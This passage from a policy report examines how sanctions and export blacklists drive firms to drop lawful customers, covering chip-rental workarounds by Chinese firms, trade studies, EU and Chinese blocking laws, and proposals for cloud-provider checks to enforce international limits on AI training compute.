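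Earlier cases involved whole countries. In December 2018, the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran, Crimea and other embargoed places, including Iranians who lived in Canada and had only visited home. US sanctions limited the services companies could provide to people living in Iran, but did not cover everyone who had once logged in from there. Slack blamed an update to its location system, apologised and restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake. It then switched to blocking connections from embargoed places, so travellers would lose service only while they were there.

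GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019. Those users kept their free public projects but lost private ones and paid services. US embargoes prohibited most services to people in those places, with an exception for personal communications, which GitHub cautiously interpreted as covering only public projects. GitHub spent about two years persuading OFAC to grant a licence, and restored full service in Iran in January 2021.

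Nayara got its service back, as did GitHub's users in Iran and most of the people Slack had cut off by mistake. But those cases involved a large company or attracted publicity. A small company that loses its account in the same way may never reach anyone who can reverse the decision. No provider publishes how many customers it has dropped because of sanctions or export controls.

### Restricted users who got computing

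During the same years, Chinese organisations rented American chips without much difficulty. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, which suppliers could not sell to China without a US licence. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud and went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account to use A100 and H100 chips.

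That sum would not train a large model, but tender documents mostly show what public bodies buy, and private companies have rented far more. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 4.8 million gigabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their company rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The data centre had asked for a Malaysian company to sign the contract, so the engineers' company set one up with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

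Several of the signals above would have failed here because the name, directors and registration were Malaysian and the data never crossed the internet. The amount of computing would still have stood out. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster came to about 38 million units, more than three times the new threshold. The data centre also seems to have known quite well who its customer was, since it asked for the local company.

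The newspaper later traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat bought them to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai AI developer. At 40,000 units each, the chips would total 92 million units.

Most of these rentals were probably legal at the time, so they are evidence of a gap in the law more than of careless providers. Amazon could truthfully say that it complied with American export rules while Chinese universities used its H100s. A rental like INF Tech's would now require a licence for the shipment to Indonesia and a further check on the tenant. It should become clearer after 17 February whether data centres will report such tenants. From that date, those already serving them must have a licence or stop.

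## Lawful technology trade lost to blacklists

Chip sellers, carriers and cloud providers do not publish the lawful orders they refuse, so economists have looked for the lost business in other data. The most detailed study finds that American suppliers drop some unlisted Chinese customers after BIS lists another of their Chinese customers. A study of export statistics finds no loss. These findings can both be right because the first study tracks trade by company and the second by product.

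### What happens to a listed company's suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers appear on a BIS list. The researchers collected 732 Chinese companies and institutions from the Entity List, the list of military end users and the Unverified List, a milder list of parties whose use of American goods BIS could not check. They searched for these parties in FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier relationships compiled from company filings, websites and news reports. The database contained 92 of the listed parties and more than 350 of their American suppliers. About half of those suppliers still had the customer around the time of the listing.

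The study compares each affected supplier with similarly sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, or none yet. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after. Tariffs and worsening relations with China should have hurt both groups, so the listing probably caused any gap that opened after it.

Affected suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists. The increase was 75% in the comparison with the most controls, but about 50% and only weakly significant with fewer controls. Affected suppliers ended an average of only 0.5 such relationships a year over the whole period, so the increase amounts to roughly half a customer to one customer per supplier in the three years after a listing.

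Affected suppliers also started about 38% to 41% fewer relationships with new Chinese customers, based on the study's estimates of −0.472 and −0.523 in logarithms. The study itself reports falls of 60% to 68%, and Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the bank's blog, repeats those figures. They seem to come from dropping the minus sign before converting the estimates to percentages.

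In February 2025 the researchers revised the study and renamed it *Securing Technological Leadership?*. The original abstract stressed that suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, "including those not targeted by export controls". The new abstract omits this and focuses on the cost to American companies, their failure to find other customers and the response of Chinese firms. The finding on untargeted customers is still in the text and tables, with the same increase of 50% to 75%. The new abstract also says that affected companies "halt sales to Chinese customers". This is too strong, because the Chinese share of their customers fell by about 30% and they kept most of them.

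The revision reports these other changes at affected suppliers, relative to similar companies:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---:|
| Total number of customers | −13% |
| Number of American customers | No clear change |
| Revenue | −8% |
| Operating profit, relative to assets | −25% |
| Employees | −7% |
| Investment | No clear change |
| Term loans from large banks | −47% |

Banks also charged affected suppliers more and lent to them for shorter periods, but did not clearly reduce their credit lines. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

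The best-known result is a $130 billion fall in market value. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than the wider market would predict, or $857 million per supplier. Multiplying by the 156 suppliers with share-price data gives

156 × $857 million ≈ $134 billion.

These share-price results cover listings from 2010 to 2022. They do not measure lost trade, because a share price reflects all of a company's expected profits. Much of the loss in share value may also come from lost sales to the listed customer, which the listing was meant to stop. The results varied widely, and for a quarter of the listings the supplier's shares did at least 2.4% better than expected.

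FactSet counts a customer that buys $10,000 of parts the same as one that buys $10 million. It also relies on public information, so a supplier that stops naming its Chinese customers may appear to have dropped them. For the main comparisons, Crosignani and colleagues left out the 17 cases, out of 156, in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This could make the effects look larger, although they report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

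### Why export statistics show no loss

*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, uses monthly data on American exports of more than 9,000 products to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021. The researchers expected exports of controlled products to China to have suffered.

Customs codes do not correspond to the codes that BIS uses for export controls. The researchers therefore made six lists of controlled products by matching descriptions by hand, adapting a German government table and using software that compares the meaning of texts. They tested whether China bought relatively less of the controlled products than other countries did. With five of the lists there was no clear difference, and with the sixth China bought slightly more. By contrast, a rise of one percentage point in Chinese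 tariffs cut American exports to China by about 2.9%.

A tariff applies to everything in a customs code, while a listing affects only sales to certain buyers. Deseatnicov and colleagues note that only $1.1 billion of the $153.8 billion of American exports to China in 2022 was shipped under a BIS licence. Their broadest lists of customs codes cover about 40% of exports to China, or roughly $62 billion at the 2022 level. If all the licensed sales had disappeared, exports in those codes would have fallen by less than 2%, which is hard to see in data that change every month.

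The main test also reveals little about what changed after the rules did, because most of the listed products stayed the same throughout. A separate test compared each quarter with early 2017 and found that exports of controlled products to China rose between mid-2018 and early 2020. Stockpiling could explain this. The researchers suggest that sales of uncontrolled items may have risen in case BIS restricted them later, hiding a fall in sales of controlled items with the same customs code.

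An example shows how the two kinds of data can disagree. Suppose American companies sell $1 billion of a product to China each year, and one supplier accounts for $100 million. BIS lists a customer that buys $20 million from this supplier, which then also drops unlisted customers worth another $20 million. Its Chinese sales have fallen by 40%. If American rivals take over the unlisted customers and other buyers stockpile an extra $20 million, total exports in millions of dollars are

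1,000 − 40 + 20 + 20 = 1,000.

The supplier has lost $20 million of lawful business, but the lawful trade has not disappeared, because rivals now make those sales. A study of products would therefore find no loss, while a study of suppliers would find a large one. The study of suppliers would also exaggerate the loss, because its comparison group includes the rivals that gained.

Product data can show a loss when a rule covers the whole product. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, studied American restrictions on all exports to China of certain products used to make chips. American chip exports fell, while exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Crosignani and colleagues found that after companies were listed, revenue rose by 14% to 17% at their suppliers in allied countries. Some of the trade that American companies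 lose therefore seems to move elsewhere. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a critic debating Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but considers foreign rivals' gains the greater danger.

### Newer studies of spillovers

The most promising recent data come from the US Census Bureau, whose records of individual exports include BIS's product codes. Basker and Kamal (2026) used them in *CTRL+EXP+DEL* to study the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies became less likely to send the restricted goods to Russia. They also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

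This is good evidence that a control can reduce trade it does not cover, but the cause is unclear. Some exporters may have become too cautious. Others may have lost so much Russian business that they could no longer afford the staff who served other markets. The 2014 restrictions applied to a country and certain products, so blacklisting one company might have smaller effects.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, examines a 2007 rule on American goods with possible military uses in China. Chinese firms sharply reduced their imports of the goods the rule covered, compared with similar goods it narrowly left out. The rule required a licence only if the exporter knew of a military use, so some of the lost imports were probably lawful. The affected firms also increased their research spending by 49% and their patenting by 41%, which suggests that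 some were learning to do without American suppliers.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being placed on the Entity List reduced companies' revenue by 58%, their workforce by 33% and their assets by 36%. Crosignani and colleagues had found that listed companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, but these figures suggest that the replacements were often inadequate. However, Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed companies had moved business to new, unlisted ones, in which case part of the lost revenue would appear in the new companies' accounts.

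### Four reasons for a lost customer

The data do not show why a supplier stops selling to an unlisted Chinese company. Early and Peterson's trade figures and the German lending data had the same limitation.

The ban itself may be responsible for lost trade with unlisted companies. Some items need a licence for any buyer in China, and a supplier cannot legally sell to an unlisted company if it knows the goods will go on to a listed one. A supplier that loses a large listed customer may also stop making a product, so lawful buyers can no longer get it either.

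Overcompliance is a second possibility. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared their other Chinese customers would resell goods to the listed company. Refusing a sale is sensible if the supplier has found specific red flags, but it is overcompliance if the only reason is that the customer is Chinese.

Suppliers may also fear that their buyers will be blacklisted later. Crosignani and colleagues call this a "wake-up call" about political risk. A company that sells a machine needing ten years of spare parts has to consider whether it will still be legal to supply the buyer in five years. Verdier counts such anticipation among the causes of overcompliance. Clearer guidance on today's rules would do little to reduce this fear.

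Finally, the customer may end the relationship before the supplier does. Chinese companies that BIS had listed formed about 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar companies did. An unlisted company that expects to be listed next has good reason to do the same. Neither version of the New York Fed study tests this explanation for the loss of untargeted customers, so its 50% to 75% increase is not a measure of overcompliance.

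Forecasts of a complete break with China are even less useful for this purpose. A 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing there. It does not measure the lawful sales that companies have refused.

### How to isolate overcompliance

To measure lost lawful trade, researchers would need suppliers' records of enquiries and refusals as well as sales. They could start with products that an ordinary Chinese buyer can receive without a licence, which would exclude most of the ban's effect from their estimates.

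Suppose that before a listing, 100 unlisted Chinese companies a year ask a supplier for such a product, and it sells to 90 of them. Afterwards 80 ask and it sells to 60. Trade data would show only that 30 sales had disappeared. The supplier's records would show that 20 companies had stopped asking, which at the old acceptance rate cost

20 × 0.90 = 18 sales.

The acceptance rate also fell from 90% to 75%, which cost

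80 × 0.15 = 12 sales.

Overcompliance or fear of future listings explains at most those 12. The researchers would have to subtract any similar change at suppliers without a listed customer, and check whether specific red flags justified some of the refusals. They could then compare one-off purchases with multi-year contracts. Fear of a penalty under current law should affect both, while fear of a future listing should mainly affect the multi-year contracts.

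Researchers could run another test using the Affiliates Rule and ownership records from before it took effect. They could compare sales to Chinese companies that were 50% to 55% owned by listed parties with sales to those that were 45% to 49% owned. The rule covered only the first group, and only for six weeks in 2025 before it was suspended. If sales to that group stayed lower after the suspension, sellers either expected the rule to return or had not changed their screening systems.

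### Keeping lawful sales alive

A licence removes most of the legal risk from a doubtful sale, but getting one can take too long. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* (2026) surveyed 31 exporters, mostly large chip companies, about their applications to BIS. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, although BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90. The average wait across all applications in 2023 was 38 days. More than half of the exporters had lost business because of delays, and some had stopped pursuing certain sales.

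Trade associations that want faster licensing distributed the survey, and companies with bad experiences were more likely to reply. The survey also did not separate applications for listed buyers from those for ordinary ones. Still, the median wait was 210 days for companies that mainly exported to China and 135 days for the others. Several respondents thought BIS was holding back applications to export to China until its leaders settled their policy.

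A delay can end a lawful sale even if BIS eventually approves it. Suppose 5% of waiting buyers give up each month. After seven months,

1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 30%

of them would have gone elsewhere, compared with about 6% after 38 days. Respondents to the CSIS survey said that customers were already looking for suppliers who did not need American licences.

An exporter can instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a sale needs a licence. The regulations require BIS to answer within 30 days, but the opinion does not commit it to granting a licence later. A published opinion can help a whole industry, as the 2009 opinion on cloud computing did until BIS changed the rules in 2026. Opinions are best for questions about what the law means and much less useful for finding out who owns a customer, because BIS would have to investigate the customer too.

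A safe harbour would protect a seller that had carried out a fixed set of checks, even if the customer later turned out to have a hidden owner on the list. This addresses overcompliance most directly, since sellers would face a lower chance of a penalty and less uncertainty about how much checking is enough. But a dishonest buyer could learn exactly which documents to prepare. BIS could limit that risk by offering the protection only for less sensitive products, not advanced AI chips. Since 2007 it has used a narrower version, which lets approved factories in China receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment.

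Opinions and safe harbours give suppliers little protection against a customer being listed later. BIS could reassure suppliers by promising them time to complete existing contracts if it lists a customer. After listing Huawei in May 2019, BIS let American companies continue supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones for 90 days, and extended the permission until August 2020. A general promise would make long contracts with unlisted customers safer, but it would also give a newly listed company time to stockpile.

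## When one state punishes compliance with another's list

Some governments penalise firms for refusing lawful customers, rather than using licences and safe harbours to protect firms that accept them. The EU and China both have blocking laws, which forbid firms to apply certain foreign sanctions.

Suppose an American bank has a branch in Shanghai, and the US Treasury puts one of the branch's Chinese customers on the SDN List. US law requires the branch to freeze the customer's account. If China has issued a blocking order against the listing, Chinese law requires the branch to keep serving the customer. The bank will then break one law or the other unless one of the governments exempts it.

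A firm that has refused more than US law requires is in an easier position. A Singaporean carrier, for example, can usually deliver products made by a Chinese company on the Entity List to Panama without breaking US or Chinese law. Stephenson Harwood's *Overcompliance in a conflict-of-laws era* (2026) therefore advises companies to separate what foreign law prohibits from what they merely prefer to avoid as a matter of policy.

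### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996. Its annex lists the foreign laws it blocks, all of them American sanctions on Cuba or Iran. People and companies in the EU may not comply with those laws, even through a subsidiary. They can claim damages from anyone who causes them a loss by applying those laws. The annex does not include the US export regulations, so a German distributor can refuse to sell to a Chinese company on the Entity List without breaking the statute.

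When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU updated the annex to its blocking statute to cover the returning US sanctions, which took effect on 5 November. Eleven days later, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank on the SDN List with a branch in Germany. The bank had always paid on time. Telekom also cut off at least four other listed companies with links to Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half of its turnover in the United States. After a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to respect the notice periods in the contracts, the company gave ordinary notice without stating a reason.

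In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the firm to comply. A firm may end a contract with a listed customer without explaining why. But if the customer sues, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the firm was complying with the blocked sanctions, the firm has to prove that it was not. German law would normally have put the whole burden of proof on Bank Melli. The court thought this could make the ban unenforceable, because evidence of a company's motives is usually in its own confidential files.

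One way for a firm to be excused is to get the European Commission's permission to comply with the American sanctions, on the grounds that disobeying them would seriously damage the firm's interests or the EU's. The Commission considers, among other things, whether the firm is under investigation in the United States, has a parent or subsidiary there, or might go bankrupt. Telekom had not applied for permission.

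A firm without permission can still argue that reversing its decision would be disproportionate. A national court then weighs the aims of the statute against the probability and size of the firm's losses, and may hold it against the firm if it did not apply for permission. Firms with more business in the United States have more to lose from American sanctions, so the ruling is more likely to excuse them.

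The penalties are also small compared with the American ones. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000. For a company that makes €1 billion of profit a year in the United States, a 0.05% chance of losing one year of that profit has the same expected cost as that fine. A German court can also declare the cancellation void, which may matter more to the company than the fine.

Governments have rarely tried to enforce the statute. *Building Castles in the Air?* (Szabados, 2023) attributes this to an "enforcement paradox": the statute is supposed to protect European companies, so officials are reluctant to punish them under it. In one of the few known cases, Austria brought proceedings against the bank BAWAG for closing Cuban customers' accounts to make itself acceptable to an American buyer. Austria dropped the case after US authorities let the bank keep the accounts. Most enforcement now comes from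 customers such as Bank Melli. Most respondents to a public consultation by the Commission thought the statute had failed to protect European firms.

### Covert compliance

The legal scholar Emmanuel Breen argues that the statute may even increase overcompliance. As Verdier explains it, a European company that fears American penalties cannot openly apply the US list or follow it too closely in its decisions. It may instead leave the Iranian or Cuban market entirely and cite reputational or money-laundering risks as the reason, which Breen calls "covert compliance".

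Suppose a German bank has 100 Iranian business customers, and the United States adds five of them to the SDN List. If the bank closes those five accounts the following week, the pattern suggests that it was applying the list, and under the Bank Melli ruling it would have to prove otherwise. If it closes all 100 and cites the cost of money-laundering checks, that reason is more plausible and may be partly true, but the other 95 customers lose their accounts although neither legal system required it.

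The argument makes sense, but there is little evidence for it. A firm that complies covertly will not say so, and a bank that left Iran in 2018 could have had good commercial reasons. The timing of a complete withdrawal could also count as evidence against a firm in court. A better test would compare how completely firms from EU countries left Iran with how completely firms from similar countries without a blocking law did. The statute clearly did not keep many companies in Iran. In early 2019, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) saw signs that EU companies considered American sanctions a greater danger than the statute.

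### China's counter-sanctions laws

China has adopted a wider set of laws since 2020, and Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) covers most of them. These laws can apply to export controls as well as sanctions, so they matter more for technology blacklists.

| Instrument | Date | Main effect on a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | September 2020 | The commerce ministry can restrict the trade and investment of a foreign firm that cuts off Chinese companies without a commercial reason |
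| Blocking rules | January 2021 | The ministry can forbid anyone in China to apply a particular foreign measure |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Chinese people and companies can sue a firm whose use of discriminatory foreign restrictions harms them |
| Implementing regulations for that law | March 2025 | Officials can summon a firm that applies such restrictions and order it to stop |
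| Regulation on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | April 2026 | Officials can forbid help with a foreign measure, including an investigation |
| Regulation on supply-chain security | April 2026 | Officials can act against supply-chain enquiries in China that break Chinese law |

The Unreliable Entity List has had little to do with how firms use American blacklists. One exception is PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, which China added in February 2025 after investigating it for boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law bars most imports made with that cotton. In April 2025, China added 11 American companies over military cooperation with Taiwan and banned them from trading with China or making new investments there. It later suspended these measures as part of trade talks. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension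 of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The extension expires at about the same time as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

China issued its first order under the blocking rules on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order covers Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreigners in China. They can ask the commerce ministry for an exemption. If they comply with the sanctions without one, they face warnings and fines, although the rules do not set an amount.

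Just before the commerce ministry publicly ordered firms not to apply the sanctions, China's financial regulator verbally told the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the same refineries, but not to call in existing ones, according to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The pause limited the banks' exposure to the sanctions. The United States had written to two Chinese banks to warn them that they could lose access to dollars, and large state banks have often complied quietly with American sanctions to avoid that.

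### Firms sued in China

Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets a Chinese company sue a firm that harms it by carrying out foreign restrictions. Companies hardly used it until 2024, when the United States put a Chinese shipbuilding contractor on the SDN List and its Swiss customer withheld a payment of about $11.86 million. A Nanjing court seized the customer's ship in a Chinese port, and the contractor then sued. The two sides settled 39 days later, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*.

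The customer could pay without breaking US law because it had obtained a licence from OFAC. In *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China's Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework*, the law firm Zhong Lun stresses that the customer also had valuable property in China and did not dispute the court's jurisdiction. A contractor whose customer had nothing in China to seize would have been in a much weaker position.

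The first judgment under Article 12 went against a carrier, Ocean Network Express of Singapore. In October 2022 it agreed to carry surveillance equipment from Shanghai to Panama for the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker on the Entity List. The subsidiary was not listed. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who would use it. The subsidiary would say only that some of the equipment was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua, and the carrier shipped everything back to Shanghai.

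The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier and its Chinese affiliate to pay the full value of the goods, about 5 million yuan ($700,000), plus interest. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the court applied the Chinese law even though the contract specified Singapore law and the listed parent was not a party to it. Nobody appealed, and China's Supreme People's Court published the case in June 2026 as a model for other courts.

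The carrier's decision was partly overcompliance, because the Entity List does not generally prohibit such a delivery. But a customer's refusal to name the final users is a standard red flag, and US sanctions covered parts of the Venezuelan government and economy. An American court might have called the same decision careful due diligence. The judgment therefore gives carriers a reason to ask fewer questions and refuse fewer customers.

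In July 2023, the Chinese energy company Haiyue sent about $40 million through JPMorgan and Citibank to an oil trader in Hong Kong, but the trader never received it. Seven months later, OFAC put the trader on the SDN List, which barred the banks from completing the payments without a licence. The delay before the listing could have been overcompliance or a justified investigation. In May 2024, the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in early 2026, and both cases are pending.

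Wingtech makes the broadest claim. It is suing its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia, and Nexperia's executives for about 8 billion yuan, arguing that they broke the law by carrying out orders from the Dutch government and courts. A court in Dongguan has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, as Zheng (2026) reports in *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*. If Wingtech wins, a company could be liable in China for obeying a court in its own country.

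### When a firm may not ask who owns a customer

A blocking law restricts what a firm may do about a listed customer, and data and secrecy laws can stop the firm from finding out that a customer has a listed owner.

Suppose the distributor selling servers to Firm A, the Malaysian data-centre company, learns that one of Firm A's shareholders is a private company in Shanghai. The distributor hires an investigator there to collect shareholder agreements and interview former staff for the ownership checks in the November 2026 chip rule. China's new supply-chain regulation lets officials act against the investigator or the distributor if the enquiry breaks any Chinese law on data or state secrets. In 2023, Chinese authorities detained five employees of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and later fined the firm about $1.5 million for carrying out investigations without approval.

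On 15 May 2026, China also forbade anyone to help with part of an EU investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU suspected that Nuctech had received unfair subsidies and had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. The same power could stop a bank from giving ownership records to American export officials, although the Nuctech case was not about sanctions. Firms that break the April 2026 regulation may also lose the right to send data out of China or receive it from abroad, according to Reed Smith. Debevoise advises companies to avoid very broad requests and to keep raw data in China where possible. For example, an investigator in Shanghai could report only whether listed parties own at least half of the shareholder, but the distributor would have to trust the answer without being able to check it.

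European data protection law is less of an obstacle. It covers information about people, not a company's shares in another company. A firm can collect an individual owner's details if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs that person's privacy. It cannot claim that an American rule legally obliges it to collect them, because the law recognises only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state. The firm therefore has to justify each kind of enquiry, which takes time but does not usually prevent the enquiry.

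Secrecy laws can hurt the companies they are meant to protect. If the distributor cannot find out who owns Firm A's Shanghai shareholder, it has an unresolved red flag and must apply for a licence or refuse the order. Firm A could then lose the sale even if the shareholder has no listed owners, because nobody can lawfully prove that it has none.

### Fewer refusals, or better hidden ones

The earlier formula for accepting a customer compared the profit margin M with the cost of enquiry C and the expected penalty p × F. A counter-law makes refusal costly too. If a firm that refuses has a chance q of paying damages D, it should serve the customer when

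M + q × D > C + p × F.

Suppose a carrier earns $2,000 on a shipment, checking it costs $1,000 and the expected American penalty is $3,000. Without a counter-law, the carrier would refuse the shipment. If refusing could cost it $700,000, as in the Hikvision case, a 0.3% chance of that loss would be enough to make it accept. Chinese law can therefore reduce refusals when the American penalty is unlikely or small, which is when overcompliance is most common.

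A large bank usually has more to lose by defying the Treasury than by being sued in China. Suppose it has a 50% chance of losing a $40 million lawsuit in China if it refuses listed customers, but a 1% chance of losing $10 billion of business if it defies the Treasury. The expected cost is $20 million for the lawsuit and $100 million for defying the Treasury. The bank will keep refusing those customers and accept the risk of lawsuits as a cost of operating in both countries. The advice to China's own banks to pause their loans fits this calculation.

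The cases so far fit the formula, but there are too few to show how firms in general have responded. The Swiss customer, the carrier and the American banks had all accepted a contract or payment before they stopped. The law has less effect on new business, because a firm can screen earlier and turn down Chinese customers before it signs anything, perhaps by saying that it has no stock. Such a refusal would be hard to challenge in court, and it would hide the reason, much as Breen describes in Europe.

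A firm with a lot of property in China could also respond by leaving. Verdier notes the same problem with Russia's counter-sanctions, which included threats to seize departing companies' assets and prosecute their staff. Those threats may have persuaded some companies to stay, but they also gave others a reason to leave before the rules became stricter.

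## Could private gatekeepers enforce an international AI agreement?

Suppose a group of countries agrees to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. An international body names the developers that break the limit, and firms in the member countries must refuse to sell them chips, rent them computers, move their money or carry their freight. The agreement would depend on the same kinds of firms that enforce today's blacklists.

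No such agreement exists as of December 2026. In September, fear of an AI catastrophe put the subject at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But by early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work. The closest thing to a working limit is the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which the United States wrote alone.

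Commentators disagree about whether a wider deal is possible. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has worked only between equals, while the United States wants a two-year lead before it talks to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to threaten new restrictions to get a mutual deal. Several older proposals describe how private firms might enforce a deal if governments reached one.

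### Checks at the cloud provider

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American cloud companies identify any customer who rents enough computing to train a frontier model. They suggested a threshold measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. A customer nearing the threshold would have to pass the company's checks before crossing it.

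The customer would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of its project. The provider would report the customer to the government if it matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include being on the Entity List or SDN List, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing than the best current models need. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider, unlike a chip seller, can cut off a customer's computing at any time.

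Egan and Heim expected some customers to evade the threshold, as bank customers had done. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and people responded by splitting their deposits. A developer could split a project among several cloud companies in the same way. The companies could catch this by sharing information about their customers, but antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what the law allows. They also drew a lesson from how few banks obeyed the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

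*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers. Providers would protect their customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off customers that broke the rules. Billing records set an upper limit on the computing a customer could have used, and power use and network traffic give some indication of what it was for.

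A provider cannot currently check finer details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code. Confidential computing, a set of security features in some chips, might eventually let a customer prove these details without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

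They also identified two weaknesses that matter for a treaty. Developers can move their work to countries with looser rules, so the scheme needs many governments to adopt it. The most advanced AI research also takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them, so these companies would be policing themselves or their business partners.

### Certifying countries, and the FATF model

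Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, addressed the first of these weaknesses by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would have to license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP
- the companies that train large models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

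A licensed data centre would have to refuse unlicensed developers and projects, account for every chip it bought, and report customers who trained frontier models. It could lose its licence if it didn't. Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones or to import products that relied on their AI.

A country might also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often leave the punishment of treaty violations to one another, because punishing a violator also hurts whoever does it. Under this plan the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues warned that if one large market left, others could follow, perhaps ending the arrangement. They also mentioned a "no undercut" policy, which existing export control groups use to stop a buyer refused by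 one member from going to another.

Trager and colleagues borrowed from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. In aviation, an international organisation audits each country's safety oversight, and the United States can bar airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* recommended FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI.

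Shlomit Wagman, FATF's best-known advocate in this debate and a former chair of its risk group, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that finance is a better comparison than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial equipment around the world. Wagman proposes shared norms, criteria based on results, expert panels to judge both states and companies, and increasingly serious consequences for those that do not comply. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds that the two countries could agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as an unusual jump in computing use, which cloud companies and chip sellers are well placed to notice.

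The FATF model has some advantages. It needed no treaty, it gives duties to private firms as well as governments, and both the United States and China are members. But FATF lists countries, not the people and companies that banks screen for, so an AI body modelled on it would still need someone to decide which developers had broken the rules.

FATF's record is also discouraging, because its own assessors have found weaknesses in private firms' preventive work in nearly every country. Wagman concedes that the system is "far from perfect". The system can still be useful if it makes money laundering slower and more expensive, but an agreement meant to stop even one dangerous training run would need much better results.

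### A draft treaty

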